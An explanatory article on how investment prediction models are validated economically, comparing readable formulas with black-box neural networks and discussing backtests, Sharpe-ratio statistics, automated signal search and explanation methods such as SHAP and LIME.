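# Interpretable and Black-Box Models in Investment: How a Predictive Signal Is Validated Economically

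## What does it mean to validate a predictive model economically?

Quantitative investing means choosing securities with a mathematical model instead of case-by-case judgement. The model uses data about each company to forecast its shares' returns, and the investor trades on the forecasts. People used to write these models by hand, but now machine-learning software often finds them by searching past data for patterns that preceded high or low returns. Some are short formulas that people can read. Others, such as neural networks, are black boxes. They contain thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell the reasons for a prediction by reading them.

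Validating a predictive model means deciding, before investing money, whether the pattern it relies on is real and whether it will last. Simonian (2024), in *Investment Model Validation*, a guide for practitioners, recommends doing this the way scientists test a theory, by trying to prove the model wrong. This is hard in markets because the S&P 500 share index, unlike a drug trial with hundreds of patients, has only one history, which nobody can rerun under different conditions.

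Economic validation is a response to that scarcity. The validator asks for an economic rationale, a reason the pattern should earn money, then works out what else should be true if the rationale is right and checks whether it is. Interpretability matters because a person can compare the rationale with the model only after finding out what the model does.

### From data to backtest

A signal is a number that a model computes for each asset on each date in order to predict its return. *AlphaSchema* (2026), a paper on finding signals with language models, has a compact definition. Let $X_t$ be a table of market data on date $t$, with one row for each of $N$ assets. A signal is then a rule $f$ that takes the last $\tau$ of these tables and returns $N$ numbers:

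$$v_t = f(X_{t-\tau+1:t})$$

One simple signal is the change in a company's plant and equipment over its last financial year, divided by its total assets a year earlier. It measures how heavily the company has been investing. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, generated about 29,000 similarly simple signals from company accounts. They wait six months after the end of the financial year before using the figures, because accounts come out late. Using them at once would introduce look-ahead bias, the error of letting a simulation use information that nobody had at the time. To turn a signal into a track record, they rank all the stocks by it each June, buy the tenth at one end of the ranking and sell short the tenth at the other end. Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less.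 With investment signals, it was profitable to short the companies that had invested most.

The result is a long-short portfolio, whose return is the return on the stocks it buys minus the return on the stocks it shorts. If the first group gains 1.2% in a month and the second gains 0.7%, the portfolio earns 0.5%. It also earns 0.5% if the first group loses 3% and the second loses 3.5%. Much of the market's general movement cancels out, which makes it easier to see whether the ranking worked.

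Repeating this every June over several decades of historical data is called a backtest, and it produces a series of monthly returns. The dates whose data the researcher used to find or fit the signal are in-sample, and all other dates are out-of-sample. A careful backtest subtracts trading costs, which can eliminate the profit.

Validation also compares the signal with known factors, which are common sources of return. Simonian describes the usual factors for shares: the market as a whole, small companies against large ones, cheap ("value") stocks against expensive ones, and momentum, which is recent winners against recent losers. A regression splits the portfolio's return into a part that these factors account for and a remainder, which investors call alpha. If alpha is about zero, the signal only reproduces known factors, and an index fund probably offers the same exposure for a lower fee.

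### Why past returns rarely settle the matter

The usual summary of a backtest is the Sharpe ratio. *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio* (O’Connor, 2024) defines it as the average return in excess of cash, divided by the standard deviation (the volatility) of that excess return. A strategy that beats cash by 5% a year with a volatility of 10% has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

To judge whether an average could be luck, statisticians divide it by its standard error, and the result is the t-statistic. By convention a value of 2 counts as significant, since a strategy with no edge would land at least that far from zero only about 5% of the time. Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, set out how the two measures connect. With average return $\hat\mu$, volatility $\hat\sigma$ and $T$ years of data,

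$$t=\frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{T}}=\text{Sharpe ratio}\times\sqrt{T}$$

With a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, $t$ should reach 2 when the square root of $T$ is 4, which takes 16 years.

A ratio of 0.5 is no straw man. Conference slides titled R/Finance's *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* list long-run ratios for the standard factors, and the formula turns each of them into a waiting time:

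| Strategy | Annual Sharpe ratio | Years until the expected t-statistic is 2 | Years for an 80% chance of reaching 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market over cash | 0.64 | 10 | 20 |
| Momentum | 0.55 | 13 | 27 |
| The 0.5 example | 0.50 | 16 | 32 |
| Value | 0.37 | 29 | 59 |
| Small companies | 0.14 | 204 | 412 |

The table includes the last column because 16 years is an optimistic figure. With average luck, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 reaches a t-statistic of 2 after 16 years, so about half of such strategies will still fall short. O'Connor stresses the neglected issue of a test's power, which is the probability that it detects an edge that exists. Low power also leads indirectly to false discoveries, because an analyst who wrongly rejects a good strategy goes on to try others, and each new try is another chance to accept one that was only lucky.

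The formula also assumes that returns follow a bell curve. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, count this among five common mistakes. The conference slides include a correction for lopsided returns, which raises the 16 years to nearly 19 for a strategy with rare large losses (a skewness of −1 and an excess kurtosis of 3 in monthly data).

Backtests commonly cover one to ten years, according to *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026). Over ten years, a strategy with an annualized Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has an expected t-statistic of 1.6, below the usual threshold of about 2. Very fast trading is the exception, since a strategy with a ratio of 3 should reach that threshold in about five months, but few investors get near 3. *LLMs for Time Series* (2024), which tests language models as stock forecasters, treats a ratio of 1 after costs as excellent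 for the final investor.

Even half a century of returns may not be enough to show whether a signal still earns a premium. In *The Value Premium*, Fama and French (2020) measured how much more value stocks earned than the market between July 1963 and June 2019. The average fell from 0.42% a month in the first half of the period to 0.11% in the second, according to BloombergQuint's *Pioneers of Value Investing Are Trying to See If It’s Dead*. Monthly returns vary so much that Fama and French could not reject the hypothesis that the expected premium had never changed. They also could not reject the hypothesis that it had been zero in recent years, as Chicago Booth's *The Value-Stock Premium Is Shrinking* explains. They found more reliable evidence of a decline when they looked beyond past returns and forecast the premium from how cheap the stocks were relative to their accounting value.

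A strategy can do well on held-out data by chance. In *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*, Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz (2018) describe a long-short strategy in New York shares that buys companies whose ticker symbol has S as its third letter and shorts those with a U. The strategy did well in-sample, from 1963 to 1988, and even better out-of-sample, from 1989 to 2015. It earned an alpha of nearly 6% a year, gained almost 50% during the financial crisis, had very low turnover and had no significant correlation with the known factors. With thousands of letter combinations to try, some were bound to look good in-sample, and this one kept performing well by luck. Statisticians have ways to correct for the number of combinations tried. Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz argue that only live trading is truly out-of-sample, because researchers already know how history went.

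More ordinary models lose part of their backtested performance out-of-sample. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) reports that the share of the backtested Sharpe ratio that remains drops considerably as a model combines more signals, and rises with the length of the backtest.

A sensible investor would reject the ticker strategy because the third letter of a ticker gives nobody a reason to overpay or underpay for a share. The strategy's returns alone would not reveal this.

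### Why a signal might pay, and what the reason is for

Some returns compensate investors for bearing risk, and the standard example is the return on shares as a whole. Shares tend to fall in recessions, when investors are also losing jobs and businesses, so people hold them only if they expect to earn more than on cash. In the capital asset pricing model, one of the theories that Simonian suggests checking models against, an asset's expected return above cash equals its beta, a measure of how strongly it moves with the market, times the market's expected return above cash. If the market is expected to beat cash by 5%, an asset with a beta of 1.5 should beat it by 7.5%. A signal that merely picks high-beta stocks will look profitable for this reason, so investors should not pay extra for it.

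Other returns come from mistakes that investors keep making. Simonian gives momentum as the most obvious example of a strategy with a behavioural basis. One common explanation is that investors anchor on their existing beliefs about a company and respond slowly to news, so the price adjusts gradually and recent winners keep rising for a while. This leaves open why better-informed traders have not removed the error. *The Statistical Limit of Arbitrage* (2023) offers one answer with a model in which traders must learn from noisy data which assets are mispriced. When mispricing is weak and rare, they cannot learn this with confidence, and the Sharpe ratio they can achieve is far below that of someone with perfect knowledge. Some errors therefore survive, and the noise that makes a signal hard to validate may also keep it profitable.

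Constraints are another source of return because they force some investors to trade at a bad price. Many insurers and bond funds can hold only a limited amount of low-rated debt. When rating agencies downgrade a company to a low rating, these investors sell its bonds whether or not the price is fair, and a buyer without such a limit can buy them cheaply.

Chen and colleagues sorted 173 published predictors by the explanation given in each original paper. The explanation was risk for about 20% and mispricing for 61%, and the remaining fifth had no settled explanation. They had no separate category for forced trading. The unexplained predictors include company size. Rolf Banz documented its link to stock returns in 1981 but conceded that he did not know the cause.

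An investor can use the rationale for a return to judge whether the return will last. A return that compensates for risk should continue as long as people dislike the risk. A return that comes from a mistake ends when enough traders learn about the mistake, and one that comes from forced sales ends when someone changes the rule that forces them.

A rationale also bears on how much to stake. Suppose an investor starts out believing that a new signal's true Sharpe ratio is probably near zero, give or take a standard deviation of $s$, and then sees a ratio of $S$ over $T$ years. The sensible estimate shrinks what the backtest showed:

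$$\text{estimate}=S\times\frac{s^2}{s^2+1/T}$$

If a ten-year backtest shows a Sharpe ratio of 0.6, the estimate of the true ratio depends on $s$. For a signal with a well-tested rationale, the investor might set $s$ at 0.3, which gives an estimate of 0.28. For a signal based on ticker letters, an $s$ of 0.1 would be generous, and it gives an estimate of 0.05. At equal volatility, an investor who wants the fastest long-run growth stakes money in proportion to the estimated ratio, and so would stake about five times as much on the first signal as on the second. These values of $s$ are only illustrations, and whether signals with a rationale deserve a higher $s$ is disputed.

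Investors also have to decide when to abandon a strategy. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 does worse than cash in nearly one year out of three, and in about one four-year stretch out of six. Even with a ratio of 1, the results of the forty simulated strategies in *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (2026) stay widely spread throughout their three years. In Institutional Investor's *After years of underperformance, everyone want to know*, Kenneth French likewise tells investors that one year and three years are statistically brief periods. A losing spell is therefore weak evidence that a strategy doesn't work, but an investor who knows why it should work can also check whether that reason still holds. If regulators let insurers keep downgraded bonds, for example, the reason for that trade is gone, and the investor can exit before the losses accumulate.

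All of this assumes a sound rationale, but it is easy to produce one that only sounds convincing. Language models now attach explanations to the formulas they generate, and *Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery* (2026) calls the danger narrative overfitting, in which a plausible story makes a chance pattern look better supported than it is.

### Readable, explained and unexplained models

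A model is interpretable by construction if a person can follow it as it stands. *Interpretability of Financial Machine Learning Models* (de la Borbolla Monge, O'Connor and colleagues) gives linear regression as a clear example, since each coefficient shows how much the prediction depends on one input. The investment signal above is another example. Practitioners call a formula like this a symbolic signal or formulaic alpha.

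A formula can be readable without having an economic reason behind it. Arnott and colleagues cite a signal that survived a strict search through 2.1 million strategies. It subtracts a company's redeemable preferred stock from its long-term debt issuance, then divides the result by the minimum rent the company has committed to pay four years ahead. Because the formula is readable, a validator can see at once that it makes little economic sense.

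Researchers can try to explain a black-box model after it has been trained by applying a separate method, an approach called post-hoc explanation. In *Empirical Asset Pricing Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Demirbaga and Xu (2024) trained four types of model on 209 company characteristics and then applied two such methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME makes small changes to the inputs around a single prediction, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to those changes. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs by comparing what the model predicts with and without each of them. For their best model, measures of past prices ranked highest under SHAP, including momentum and how close a share was to its high for the year. A validator can compare this ranking with an economic rationale, but the ranking only approximates the model.

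A validator who has no explanation of how a black-box model works can examine only its inputs, predictions and returns. Validation then depends mostly on the returns, recorded for as many years as it takes to judge the model.

### Who validates, and what they can see

The researcher who built the model sees nearly everything, including the data, the code and the failed attempts, but also most wants to believe in it. Arnott and colleagues describe how researchers test and polish promising models and quickly drop weak ones, so the selection of surviving models is biased.

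An independent validator is a colleague or outside auditor who had no part in building the model. Simonian recommends giving the validator a full set of documents, detailed enough that any technically able person in the firm could rebuild the model and rerun its tests. The documents include failed attempts only if the researcher recorded them.

The investment committee, the senior people who approve a strategy, usually has less information to work from. Simonian proposes a second, plainer set of documents for those who must approve a model but cannot follow all the mathematics. Such a document can include a short formula in full, but it can only give someone's description of a neural network.

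The allocator, an institution such as a pension fund that hires outside managers to invest its money, is furthest away. Managers guard their formulas, so an allocator may see little more than monthly returns, a presentation and the answers to its questions. *Performance Evaluation*, a set of course notes, covers the similar problem of a hedge fund deciding whether to take on an outside team. The fund judges the team by its appraisal ratio, which is the Sharpe ratio of the part of the return that known factors do not explain. To be 70% sure that a team's true ratio is above 0.5, the fund should require an observed ratio of about 1.02 after one year, 0.76 after four and 0.63 after sixteen. A team whose true ratio is 0.8 would fall short of the one-year threshold more than half the time.

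Allocators ask for reasons, and black-box models make those reasons hard to give. Demirbaga and Xu cite a 2023 survey by the fund manager Invesco, which found that half of systematic investors already used AI in their process and that explaining its decisions to stakeholders was a major concern. Allocators also can't rely on an outside body to vet these products. Simonian points out that investment products have no equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a drug before anyone can sell it.

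## What can be checked in a formula but not in a network's weights?

An independent validator can find many faults in a formula before looking at any returns. Each part of a formula stands for something outside the model, such as a price or a line in a company's accounts, so the validator can compare the formula with what people know about those things. The validator can't check a neural network's weights this way because they don't stand for such things.

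### The parts of a formula

*Towards Autonomous Formulaic Alpha Discovery*, a survey of the automated search for signals, describes a symbolic signal as a combination of data fields, operators and windows. A field is a column of market data, an operator is a calculation, and a window is the number of past days that the calculation covers. In *Alpha Discovery via Grammar-Guided Learning and Search*, Yang, Hao and colleagues (2026) build all their signals from a short list of parts:

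| Part | What the list allows |
|---|---|
| Data fields | Opening, highest, lowest and closing price; number of shares traded (volume); average price weighted by volume |
| Constants | −0.1, −0.05, −0.01, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 |
| Windows | 20, 30 or 40 days |
| Operators on one value | Absolute value, sign, logarithm |
| Operators on two values | Add, subtract, multiply, divide, raise to a power, take the larger or the smaller |
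| Operators over a window | Mean, standard deviation, change, rank and a dozen others |
| Operators on two fields over a window | Covariance, correlation |

Software usually stores such a formula as an expression tree. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha²*, give a textbook example:

$$\frac{\text{close}-\text{open}}{\text{high}-\text{low}}$$

The signal (close − open) / (high − low) can be drawn as a tree, with the four prices as leaves, a subtraction on each of two branches and a division at the top. If a share opens at 50, trades between 49 and 53 and closes at 52, the signal is 2 / 4, or 0.5. Traders use it to bet on reversals, so they would short shares with high values because they expect a strong rise within the day to fade. Signals from company accounts have the same structure, with fields such as sales or inventory as leaves.

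### How software searches for formulas

Even a short list of operators and inputs allows an enormous number of formulas. Xu and colleagues consider 40 operators that each take two inputs, and 20 possible inputs. One step has 40 × 20 × 20 = 16,000 choices, and fifteen steps give about $10^{63}$ combinations.

A search program can test only a tiny fraction of the possible formulas, so it needs a score to guide its search. The usual score is the information coefficient, which is the correlation between a signal's values for all stocks on one day and those stocks' later returns, averaged over many days. Even good scores are low. On S&P 500 shares, the best method that Yang and colleagues tested reached 0.046, so its combined signal accounted for roughly 0.2% of the variation in returns across stocks.

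The oldest kind of search imitates evolution. The program starts with a population of random trees, makes new ones by changing a branch or swapping branches between two trees, keeps the best scorers, and repeats. The survey names bloat and redundancy as two common problems. Bloat means that formulas grow longer without getting better. Redundancy means that the population fills up with formulas that look different but produce nearly the same numbers.

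Reinforcement learning builds a formula one piece at a time. The program is rewarded according to how well its formulas score, and over many attempts it learns which early choices tend to lead to high scores. Both Alpha² and the system of Yang and colleagues combine this with tree search, the method behind the strongest Go programs, and use neural networks to estimate how promising a partial formula is. The search relies on a black box, but it produces a formula that a person can read without knowing how the networks work.

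Language models can write a formula from an idea stated in words. Huang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaRLM*, gave a model the title and abstract of a finance paper, along with the permitted fields and operators, and asked for a formula and its financial interpretation. They then trained the model with rewards for formulas that ran without error and separated high-return stocks from low-return ones. Only the formula affected the reward, so a false interpretation did not lower it.

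### Reading a signal based on inventory

Suppose that a search returns this signal, to be traded short:

$$\frac{\text{inventory}_t-\text{inventory}_{t-1}}{\text{assets}_{t-1}}$$

Here $t$ is the latest financial year, and inventory is a company's stock of materials and unsold goods. Firm A's inventory rises from 100 to 130, and firm B's falls from 100 to 95. Both firms had assets of 1,000 a year earlier, so the signal is 0.03 for A and −0.005 for B. An investor who trades the signal short buys companies with low values and shorts companies with high ones, and so prefers B.

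One plausible rationale is that goods pile up when customers stop buying them, and that investors who watch only reported profit notice late. Profit can look healthy in the meantime because a company does not count the cost of making goods as an expense until it sells them.

The validator can first check when each figure in the formula became public. Last year's figures have been public for a long time, but this year's inventory has not. A company whose year ends in December often publishes its accounts in February or March, so a backtest that trades on them in January has look-ahead bias. A less obvious fault can arise when a company restates old accounts, because some databases overwrite the original figures with the corrected ones. The validator can't see this in the formula, but the formula narrows the search to two columns of data.

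Huang and colleagues automate part of this check. Their program computes a signal's past values, recomputes them after adding later data, and rejects the formula if any past value has changed. This catches a formula that uses future prices, but it would miss an overwritten inventory figure, because that figure is wrong in both runs.

A formula's units can also be checked. Inventory and assets are both amounts of money, so their ratio is a pure number and can be compared between companies that report in dollars and in yen. Xu and colleagues make their program check units while it builds a formula. Once it has written close minus open, which is an amount of money, it may add another price but not a number of shares. *AI Descartes* (2021), a paper on deriving scientific laws from data, points out that this check rules out almost nothing if constants can have units too, because the right constant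 can convert any quantity into any other.

Yang and colleagues do not check units, and one of their formulas is

$$\frac{\text{open}}{0.1}-\text{Cov}(\text{volume},\text{high},20)$$

The formula is ten times the opening price minus the covariance, over 20 days, between the number of shares traded and the day's highest price. For a share that trades at 20, the first term is 200. If its daily volume typically varies by a million shares and its daily high by 0.5, with a correlation of 0.3, the second term is 150,000, so the opening price hardly affects the result. If the data supplier counted volume in lots of 100 shares, the second term would be only 1,500, and the ranking of stocks could change. The formula still did better than the human-written one it replaced, raising the information coefficient from 0.002 to 0.043 on data that the search had not used. A signal with mismatched units can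 therefore be useful, but its ranking of stocks depends on a unit that nobody chose for an economic reason.

The sign is perhaps the most useful thing to check. The rationale for the inventory signal implies that companies with the most new inventory will do worst. If the backtest had shown them doing best, that would have counted against the rationale, however good the profits. Automated search can skip this test. In *AgonAlpha*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe language models that submit formulas to WorldQuant BRAIN, a platform that scores outside researchers' signals. When a finalist loses money, the software reverses its sign, so the direction can come from the backtest alone. One signal in their catalogue buys companies that many traders have sold short, although such companies are usually expected to do badly. A second language model, which reviews each report, flagged the explanation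 as inadequate. The platform still gave the signal its top grade, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.32 for 2019 to 2023.

AlphaRLM does not require a formula to have a direction, because the reward is the gap between the highest-earning and lowest-earning of 100 groups of stocks, wherever those two groups fall in the ranking.

The formula's denominator can also be checked. Dividing by last year's assets causes no problem for A and B, but a shell company with assets of 2 that acquires goods worth 3 would score 1.5, fifty times A's value. It would land among the most extreme companies because it was tiny, whether or not its goods were selling. A minimum company size fixes this. The share-price example has the same weakness, because if a share trades at only one price all day, high minus low is zero and the signal is undefined.

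A validator can also ask what each term is for and what would happen without it. Without the subtraction, the signal would measure how much inventory a company holds, and trading on it would mean shorting retailers and buying software companies every year, which is a bet on industries. Without the division, it would mostly pick out very large companies. Using last year's assets also keeps the new inventory out of the denominator. If the rationale is right, dividing by last year's sales instead should work about as well. If the profit disappears after such a small change, the search probably found a quirk of that formula.

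Finally, the validator can list in advance the cases in which the signal would be wrong. A company may stock up because it is about to launch a product or because it fears a shortage of parts. It may have bought a competitor, whose goods now appear in its accounts. A rise in the price of copper can increase the value of a company's copper inventory even if the quantity has not changed. A bank has no inventory, so it scores zero and ranks between A and B, although the rationale does not apply to banks. Most of these cases suggest a test. For example, the signal should get stronger when the backtest leaves out companies that made acquisitions.

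### A network with 3,713 parameters

Now take a small neural network that predicts returns from 94 numbers about each company, one of which is the inventory ratio. Between the inputs and the prediction it has three hidden layers, with 32, 16 and 8 units. Each unit multiplies every number from the layer before by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. If the total is positive, the unit passes it on, and otherwise it passes on zero. A final step combines the last 8 numbers into one prediction. Counting all the weights and constants gives

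$$(94+1)\times 32+(32+1)\times 16+(16+1)\times 8+(8+1)=3{,}713$$

None of these parameters can be interpreted on its own. Suppose the weight between the inventory ratio and one unit in the first layer is −0.4. The minus sign does not mean that rising inventory lowers the prediction, because later weights may also be negative and the unit may output zero for many companies. There are also 32 × 16 × 8 = 4,096 paths from the inventory ratio to the prediction.

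The size of a weight is just as uninformative. Doubling every weight and constant that feeds into a unit and halving every weight that leads out of it leaves the predictions unchanged. Reordering the units within each layer also leaves them unchanged, and that alone gives about $10^{53}$ versions of the same model.

A validator can therefore study the network only from outside, but can still run useful checks. The 94 inputs are ordinary columns of data, so their dates and units can be checked as before. The look-ahead test from AlphaRLM also works on a trained network, since it only compares outputs. The validator can also raise firm A's inventory from 130 to 140, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the predicted return falls. Repeating this for every company shows how often the network's predictions match the rationale. Feeding in the shell company's data shows how the network handles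 an extreme value. Training the network again from different random starting weights shows whether it picks the same stocks.

These experiments cover only the cases that someone tries. In the formula, more inventory always means a higher value, so the validator can read off the direction for every company, now and in the future. With the network, the validator might find that the prediction falls for 95% of companies, but would still not know what happens for the other 5% or for next year's companies. Trying every combination of inputs is infeasible, because even if each input could take only two values, there would be $2^{94}$ combinations, or about $2\times10^{28}$. Methods such as SHAP make the probing more systematic, but they only approximate the model.

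A network that reverses the sign for some companies may be right. Inventory built up before a successful launch is good news, for example, and a network with the right inputs might learn to recognize it, which the formula cannot do. But the validator has no easy way to tell whether a given reversal reflects a real pattern like this or noise that the network has memorized.

### When a formula is too long to follow

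Adding terms to a formula soon makes it hard to read. The highest-scoring signal in the AgonAlpha catalogue, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.48, uses prices of options. A put is the right to sell a share at a fixed price, a call is the right to buy one, and implied volatility measures how expensive an option is. The signal starts from the gap between the implied volatility of puts and that of calls, added up over options lasting 30, 60 and 90 days. It then uses three quantities:

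- $S$ is the 48-day average of this gap with its sign reversed, measured relative to other companies in the same sector.
- $I$ is the same average, measured relative to the company's narrower industry.
- $F$ is a 60-day average of how the share's forward price, its price for later delivery, changes between 30 and 90 days. It also has its sign reversed and is relative to the sector.

The score is

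$$\text{sign}(S)\,|S|^2\times|I|^2\times|F|^4$$

which the formula then compares across the sector once more. It updates the score only while a 20-day average of the ratio of outstanding long-dated puts to calls is below 1. Otherwise it keeps the last value.

The rationale is that heavy demand for puts, which insure against a fall in the share price, is a bad sign, so companies with expensive puts should score low. Each part of the formula looks consistent with that, but the whole formula is not always. For example, a company that compares well with its sector and badly with its industry, with $S=1$, $I=-0.5$ and $F=1$, scores 0.25. If its puts become more expensive, so that $S$ and $I$ both fall by 0.1, its score rises to $0.81\times0.36=0.29$, whereas the rationale implies that it should fall.

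A validator can work this out by hand from the formula, which isn't possible with a network, but few people would see it at a glance. The powers also let a handful of companies dominate the portfolio, because a company that is twice as extreme as another on all three measures gets 256 times the score. Ye and colleagues themselves describe the powers as an overfitting risk.

### When a black box combines the formulas

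Investors rarely trade on one formula. Huang and colleagues kept 1,000 of the formulas that their language model wrote and used them all as inputs to XGBoost, a program that adds up the predictions of many decision trees. If a validator took ten minutes to read each formula, reading them all would take about four working weeks, and the validator would still not know how the final model uses them. A high inventory ratio might lower the prediction for one company and raise it for another, depending on the other 999 values, so checking the sign of each formula would not establish the sign of its effect.

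When formulas are added up with fixed weights, each one pushes the prediction in the same direction for every company. Huang and Fan (2026), in *Beyond Prompting*, combine signals written by a language model in two ways. Their main benchmark is a linear combination, chosen because it is easy to audit, and their second version uses LightGBM, a tree-based program that can capture interactions. The linear version had a Sharpe ratio of 2.75 in US shares. Any claim that a strategy is interpretable should cover how the formulas are combined as well as the formulas themselves.

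### When a readable formula has no reason behind it

Formulas found by automated search often have no rationale. Xu and colleagues say this about signals from earlier search programs, and *Cognitive Alpha Mining via LLM-Driven Code-Based Evolution* (2025) adds that such formulas are often needlessly complex. Newer systems ask a language model for a rationale, which someone must then check against the formula.

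They do not always match. One AgonAlpha report repeatedly said that its signal used the residual of a regression, the part of a return that another return does not explain. The operator in the formula actually returned the slope of the regression. The reviewing model looked up the operator's documentation, found the mismatch and cut the signal's score to zero. Similarly, Yang and colleagues present the following formula as a measure of the volatility of "inverse trading volume", and so of how hard a share is to trade:

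$$\log\left|\text{Std}(0.05-\text{volume},\,40)\right|$$

But subtracting a variable from a constant does not change its standard deviation, so the 0.05 and the minus sign have no effect, and the formula measures how much ordinary volume varies. That number tends to be largest for the most heavily traded shares, which are the easiest to trade. Anyone who knows how a standard deviation is defined can catch the error, but no comparable check exists for a description of a network's weights.

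Several groups have automated this kind of comparison. In *QuantaAlpha* (2026), a language model checks that the hypothesis, description, formula and code agree. *AlphaLogics* (2026) reports a stricter test. The researchers had a language model explain existing formulas, rebuilt the formulas from the explanations alone, and compared their outputs with the originals'. When the explanations used financial terms, the rebuilt formula behaved like the original in 92% to 99% of cases. The explanations therefore described the formulas accurately, but this does not show that anyone has a reason to overpay for the shares the formulas would short. The signal based on preferred stock and minimum rent, which survived a search through 2.1 million strategies, would probably pass the same test.

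*FaVOR* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses market data to check whether a formula measures what it is meant to. For a formula meant to detect heavy trading, the program sorts stocks into five groups by the formula's value and checks whether trading gets heavier from one group to the next. The check doesn't use future returns, so a formula can pass even if the hypothesis behind it, that heavy trading precedes high returns, is false.

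A reader also cannot learn anything from a formula about the ones that the researcher discarded. *Auditing LLM Alpha-Factor Mining* (He, 2026) examined a published catalogue of 1,837 formulas from a language-model project. None had failed out-of-sample, but this was meaningless because the project had left out every formula that did. The audit then tested a separate pool of 1,047 formulas, including failures, on forty Chinese shares in 2024 and 2025. Of the 923 that it could score, 252 ranked the shares the wrong way round on average. The other 671 had positive scores, but so did some simple signals that involved no search, and the audit concluded that the results were not evidence of skill. AgonAlpha publishes its failures as well as its successes. Its records show that each search was designed to test 31 versions of a formula before submitting one, a number that nobody could work out from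 the formula itself.

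## Can an explanation of a black box take the place of a readable model?

A validator could see from the inventory formula which data the signal used, whether each item raised or lowered the prediction, and that this direction was the same for every company. With a neural network, the validator has to get these facts from a post-hoc explanation. The main explanation methods identify the data and the directions fairly well when the inputs measure different things, but company data often overlap. None of these methods can guarantee that an item's direction is the same for every company.

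### Sharing out a prediction among the inputs

SHAP comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. SHAP treats a model's inputs as the players, and the winnings are the gap between the prediction for one company and the average prediction for all companies. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the formula for input $j$ in its widely used form:

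$$\phi_j=\sum_{J\subseteq D\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(J\cup\{j\})-v(J)\bigr]$$

Here $D$ is the set of all $d$ inputs and $J$ is any group of them that leaves out $j$. The quantity $v(J)$ is the model's average prediction when the inputs in $J$ keep this company's values and the others take values from the rest of the data. The bracket is the change in this average when $j$ joins the group. The fraction is the chance that exactly the inputs in $J$ come before $j$ in a random order, so $\phi_j$ is the average of this change over all orders.

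A toy model with two inputs shows the arithmetic. It predicts next month's return from whether a company's inventory has grown a lot and whether its sales are growing fast:

| | Slow sales growth | Fast sales growth |
|---|---|---|
| High inventory growth | −1.2% | 0.4% |
| Low inventory growth | 0% | 0% |

If the four cases are equally common, the average prediction is −0.2%. Firm A has high inventory growth and slow sales growth. Adding inventory growth first moves the average from −0.2% to −0.4%, the average of the top row. Adding sales growth first moves it to −0.6%, and adding inventory growth next moves it to −1.2%. Inventory growth contributes −0.2 points in one order and −0.6 in the other, so its SHAP value is the mean of the two, −0.4. The same steps give −0.6 for sales growth. The two SHAP values add up to −1.0, the gap between A's prediction and the average prediction.

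Firm C has high inventory growth and fast sales growth, perhaps because it is stocking up for a launch. Inventory contributes −0.2 if it is added first and +0.2 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is zero. Yet if C's inventory growth were low, the prediction would fall from 0.4% to 0%. A validator who took the zero to mean that inventory made no difference to C's prediction would be wrong.

With 94 inputs, the formula sums over $2^{93}$ groups, so software uses shortcuts. *RoSHAP* (2026), a paper on making attributions more stable, lists an efficient version for models built from decision trees and approximate ones for neural networks and other black boxes. To describe a whole model, analysts usually average the absolute SHAP values over many predictions. This gives a ranking like the one Demirbaga and Xu obtained, but it drops the signs.

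### Imitating the model with a simpler one

LIME fits its simple model $g$, usually a linear one, to the black box's outputs for many altered copies of one company's data, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. As Brigo, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability in deep learning for finance*, explain, it chooses $g$ by minimising

$$L(f,g,\pi)+\Omega(g)$$

$L$ is the squared mismatch between $g$ and the black box $f$, weighted by closeness $\pi$, and $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation.

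The analyst has to choose how far the altered copies of a firm may differ from the original. Suppose a network predicts 0% for companies whose inventory ratio is below 0.025 and −1% for the rest, and firm A's ratio is 0.03. If the copies' ratios differ from A's by at most 0.004, they all score −1%, the fitted slope is zero, and inventory looks irrelevant. If they differ by up to 0.02, the slope is negative. Both slopes are fair descriptions of the network within their own range, so a validator needs to know which range the analyst chose.

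A global surrogate is a readable model, such as a small decision tree, that imitates the whole black box. The analyst trains it to predict the black box's output instead of actual returns, then measures how often the two agree. A surrogate that usually agrees with the black box can still misrepresent the portfolio. With 1,000 stocks, a long-short portfolio that trades the top and bottom tenths holds 200. A surrogate that places 90% of the stocks correctly misplaces the other 100, which could make up half the portfolio.

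### A fingerprint for currency models

Investors mostly want to know whether a complex model has found anything that a linear regression would miss. Li, Turkington and Yazdani (2020), in *Beyond the Black Box*, three researchers at State Street, designed a method for this and named it a model fingerprint. It starts from partial dependence, which is the average prediction when one input is fixed at a chosen value and the other inputs take every combination found in the data. Repeating this for many values of the input $x_k$ traces a curve $\hat f_k$. For a linear regression the curve is a straight line whose slope is the coefficient. Li and colleagues then measure three effects:

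- The linear effect comes from the best-fitting straight line through the curve. It is the average absolute distance of the line's predictions from their mean.
- The nonlinear effect is the average absolute distance between the curve and that line.
- The interaction effect covers a pair of inputs. It is the average absolute size of what remains when the two separate curves are subtracted from the joint prediction for the pair, after centring each of them on zero.

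The linear, nonlinear and interaction effects are all in units of predicted return, so an analyst can compare them across models. For the toy model, the linear effect is 0.2 points for inventory and 0.4 for sales, the nonlinear effects are zero, and the interaction is 0.4. An interaction that large means the direction of one input's effect probably depends on the other input, which firm C's SHAP value did not show.

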